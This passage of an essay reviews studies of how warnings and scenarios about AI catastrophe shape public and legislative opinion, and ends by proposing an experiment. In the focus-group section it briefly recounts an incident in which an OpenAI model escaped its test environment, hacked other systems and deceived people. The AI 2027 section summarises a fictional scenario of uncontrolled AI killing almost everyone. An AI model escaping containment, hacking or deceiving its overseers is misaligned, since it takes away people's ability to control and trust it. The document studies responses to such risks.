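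An official scenario in which AI agents shut down hospitals would fall between the themes in these tests. It involves loss of control, like many arguments about extinction, but the harm is local and familiar. The poor scores for extinction would therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond, as would the high scores for jobs in America and environmental harm in Britain.

### Real incidents and the people who warn

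The research company Engagious tested how reactions to a warning about catastrophe vary with the support behind it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reaction to each part of a script.

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the company replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like guesswork in July now seemed plausible,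 including to conservatives.

The incident may not account for the whole change. The August script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument about AI making people stupid with a stronger one about AI being dehumanising. The August groups were also made up of different people and came a few weeks later. Engagious gives no sample size or figure for the change, so the result is useful mainly as a hypothesis to test properly. The hypothesis fits the behaviour of British and Australian ministers, who cited incidents and laboratory tests to justify action on AI.

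The July groups supported all six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some laws may therefore win public support without a frightening scenario, though one might still affect how much people care about them.

A long discussion can apparently change opinions a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation about AI at Harvard University. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, when 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

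But people who spend an evening on this subject aren't typical, and this audience, which started at 50%, was already very worried. There was also no comparison group. Those who knew less beforehand changed their estimates more. If the same is true of the wider public, a government that publishes a detailed account early may have more influence than one that waits until everyone has heard the arguments.

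### A disaster in the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of an official document about a risk's consequences. The researchers divided 894 people into three groups. One group read a scenario from a NATO workshop that described how a cyber attack on satellites would affect everyday life. Another used an AI system to write a story about the same kind of attack in their own lives, with details such as their job and commute. The third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A similar experiment with 1,007 people was about cuts to science funding, but its fixed text was about a girl whom researchers had cured of cancer.

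The researchers measured how close the danger felt and how much people supported policies to address it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. The last column is the difference between the other two, so it is only a rough estimate of the fixed text's effect.

| Outcome | Personal story compared with unrelated writing | Personal story compared with fixed text | Fixed text compared with unrelated writing |
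|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites: how close the danger felt | 0.90 | 0.38 | About 0.52 |
| Satellites: policy support | 0.67 | 0.54 | About 0.13 |
| Science funding: how close the problem felt | 0.80 | 0.36 | About 0.44 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.10 | 0.16 | About −0.06 |

The NATO scenario apparently made an attack feel much closer but hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. With about 300 people in each group, an effect of 0.13 could be due to chance. The result resembles those of the New Zealand weather survey, in which a description of damage made people more concerned but no more inclined to act, and of the polls taken around *The Day After*.

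Personal stories increased support for spending on satellite security by about half a standard deviation compared with the NATO scenario, and willingness to oppose funding cuts by slightly less. They made little difference to support for science funding, perhaps because Americans already have political opinions about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites, which they considered less polarising. AI risk in 2026 was probably more polarising than satellites but less so than science funding.

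A government could publish a tool that turned its AI scenario into a story about each citizen's own town and workplace. This would be hard to justify without great care, because the story would make the disaster feel closer without adding any evidence that it was likely. Carroll found the same problem when people imagined an election result. A more modest alternative would be a table of effects by region or occupation, where a nurse could look up what the scenario meant for hospitals.

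### Emails to state legislators

Online surveys of a few thousand voters can show how public opinion might move, but laws depend on legislators, who have less time and more advisers. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States. In the experiment, described in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), they sent each office one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

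The messages combined three kinds of content with two themes. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest described only the think tank. The theme was either competition between countries or the social and ethical effects of AI. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

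The academic article on the experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with a description of the think tank. The two were about equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10% of offices had engaged with the description, about 13% would have engaged with the expert information or the stories.

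The ethical theme did as well as the economic one. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did states with less experience of AI policy. This is a problem for low-cost efforts to inform legislators, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need help most but were the least likely to respond.

Even on a technical subject, a story attracted as much interest as a fact sheet, which is encouraging for people who want to write about AI in concrete terms. But Williams's story was about something that had already happened to one man. Legislators might be more sceptical of a story about a future disaster, or more interested in it.

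Engagement is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. A click takes little effort and may come from a staff member, and an opponent of AI regulation might open a fact sheet to prepare a reply. Voting on a bill requires a legislator to take a public position that party leaders, donors and voters can hold against them, and to decide whether that particular bill would work. A legislator can find an account of AI risk interesting and still think the bill is badly written. The emails could influence which subjects legislators read about, which matters when a subject is new, but the experiment can't show whether any of them changed their position.

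Experiments can measure outcomes closer to actual votes. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a group of legislators in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare legislators' positions on the bills he had briefed them about with their positions on the others. The study wasn't about disasters or AI, but its method would work for both.

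Later research on AI and legislators has mostly measured legislators' opinions. Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, studied how AI policy becomes partisan, using debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and a survey of 129 state legislators. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Such surveys can show that opinions changed from one year to the next, but not whether a document, ChatGPT or a constituent's complaint changed them.

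Campaigners have some evidence that warnings of extinction work better on legislators than on the public. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum credits such warnings with helping ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, which is a stronger commitment than a click. However, the team presumably met many of these parliamentarians in person, and some may already have agreed.

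### AI 2027

"AI 2027", the best-known detailed account of an AI disaster, has no official status. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. The scenario advances a few months at a time. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and by late 2027 the best systems far surpass humans. There are two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to build AI they can control. The British government's Take-Off scenario has a similar plot but far fewer dates and numbers.

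In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A long scenario can evidently reach the top of a government, but nothing in the interview suggests that this one changed what Vance wanted to do. The plot includes a close race with China, so a reader could take it as a reason to slow down or to hurry.

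Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the story did much to mobilise the public. They argue that people have a poor feel for exponential growth, so a story of accelerating progress seems unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. This is plausible, but they inferred it from general psychology research. Their own experiment used messages of a sentence or so, which can't show how someone would respond to an hour of reading.

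Critics have mainly objected to the scenario's precision. In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind the dates. In one version of the model, progress sped up so sharply that the forecast date fell within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The result depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on the data. The forecasters accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model. The scenario's title was also more precise than their beliefs. Kokotajlo's own median estimate at publication was 2028.

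As in the hospital example, the probabilities multiply. If a plot has ten important steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. This is a good reason not to plan for the exact story, but not to dismiss the general claim, because AI could speed up AI research in many ways that don't involve a theft by China or any particular month. The forecasts and reasoning were published alongside the story, which allowed titotal to find the problems, but someone who read only the story would have seen the dates and not the doubts about them.

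### How to test an official document

No published experiment seems to have compared people who read an official document on the consequences of AI with people who read a general warning. The British government's public workshops on its 2023 scenarios had no comparison group, and the NATO scenario was about satellites.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on the public. Researchers could randomly give each participant one of four texts of about the same length:

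| Text | What would happen | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Nothing about AI | None |
| Abstract warning | AI systems could escape human control and cause serious harm | None |
| Consequence document | AI agents disrupt hospitals and payments, with figures for deaths, lost services and recovery time | None |
| Consequence document with likelihood | The same events and figures | A range, such as 1–5% over five years |

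Comparing the abstract warning with the consequence document would show the effect of detail when the danger is the same. Adding the likelihood would show whether readers use it to correct the impression the story gives. The focus groups suggest that many people distrust warnings from AI executives, so researchers could also tell half the participants that the text came from the government and the other half that it came from an AI company.

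Two other studies have features that would be useful in experiments on official warnings. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" group that reads articles about severe risks, to check that a single reading session can shift opinions at all. Without this check, a null result might only mean that the measurements were too crude. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some participants read a description of how an AI tool fails and others imagine the failure themselves. The same method could show whether officials are describing dangers that people would have thought of anyway.

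Participants should estimate the likelihood of the disaster as a percentage, then say whether they would support a specific law with a stated cost. They could also be given the chance to email their representative. Asking the same questions a month later would show whether any effects lasted. If officials put the chance at 1–5% and readers come away believing it is 40%, the document has misinformed them, even if it also persuaded them to support a sensible law.

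Researchers would need about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 6,300 for all four texts, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. With groups of 300, as in the satellite experiment, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more.

Legislators are harder to study because there are few of them. Britain has 650 MPs, and an experiment that split them into two groups could detect only effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. MPs also talk to one another, so those who hadn't received the document would soon hear about it. Zelizer's design partly gets around the small numbers because each legislator provides several observations. Researchers could write consequence documents for a dozen bills on different dangers, including AI, and brief each legislator on a random few before the votes. They could then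 look at amendments, questions to ministers and votes. With only one or two AI bills, they would learn more about consequence documents in general than about AI.
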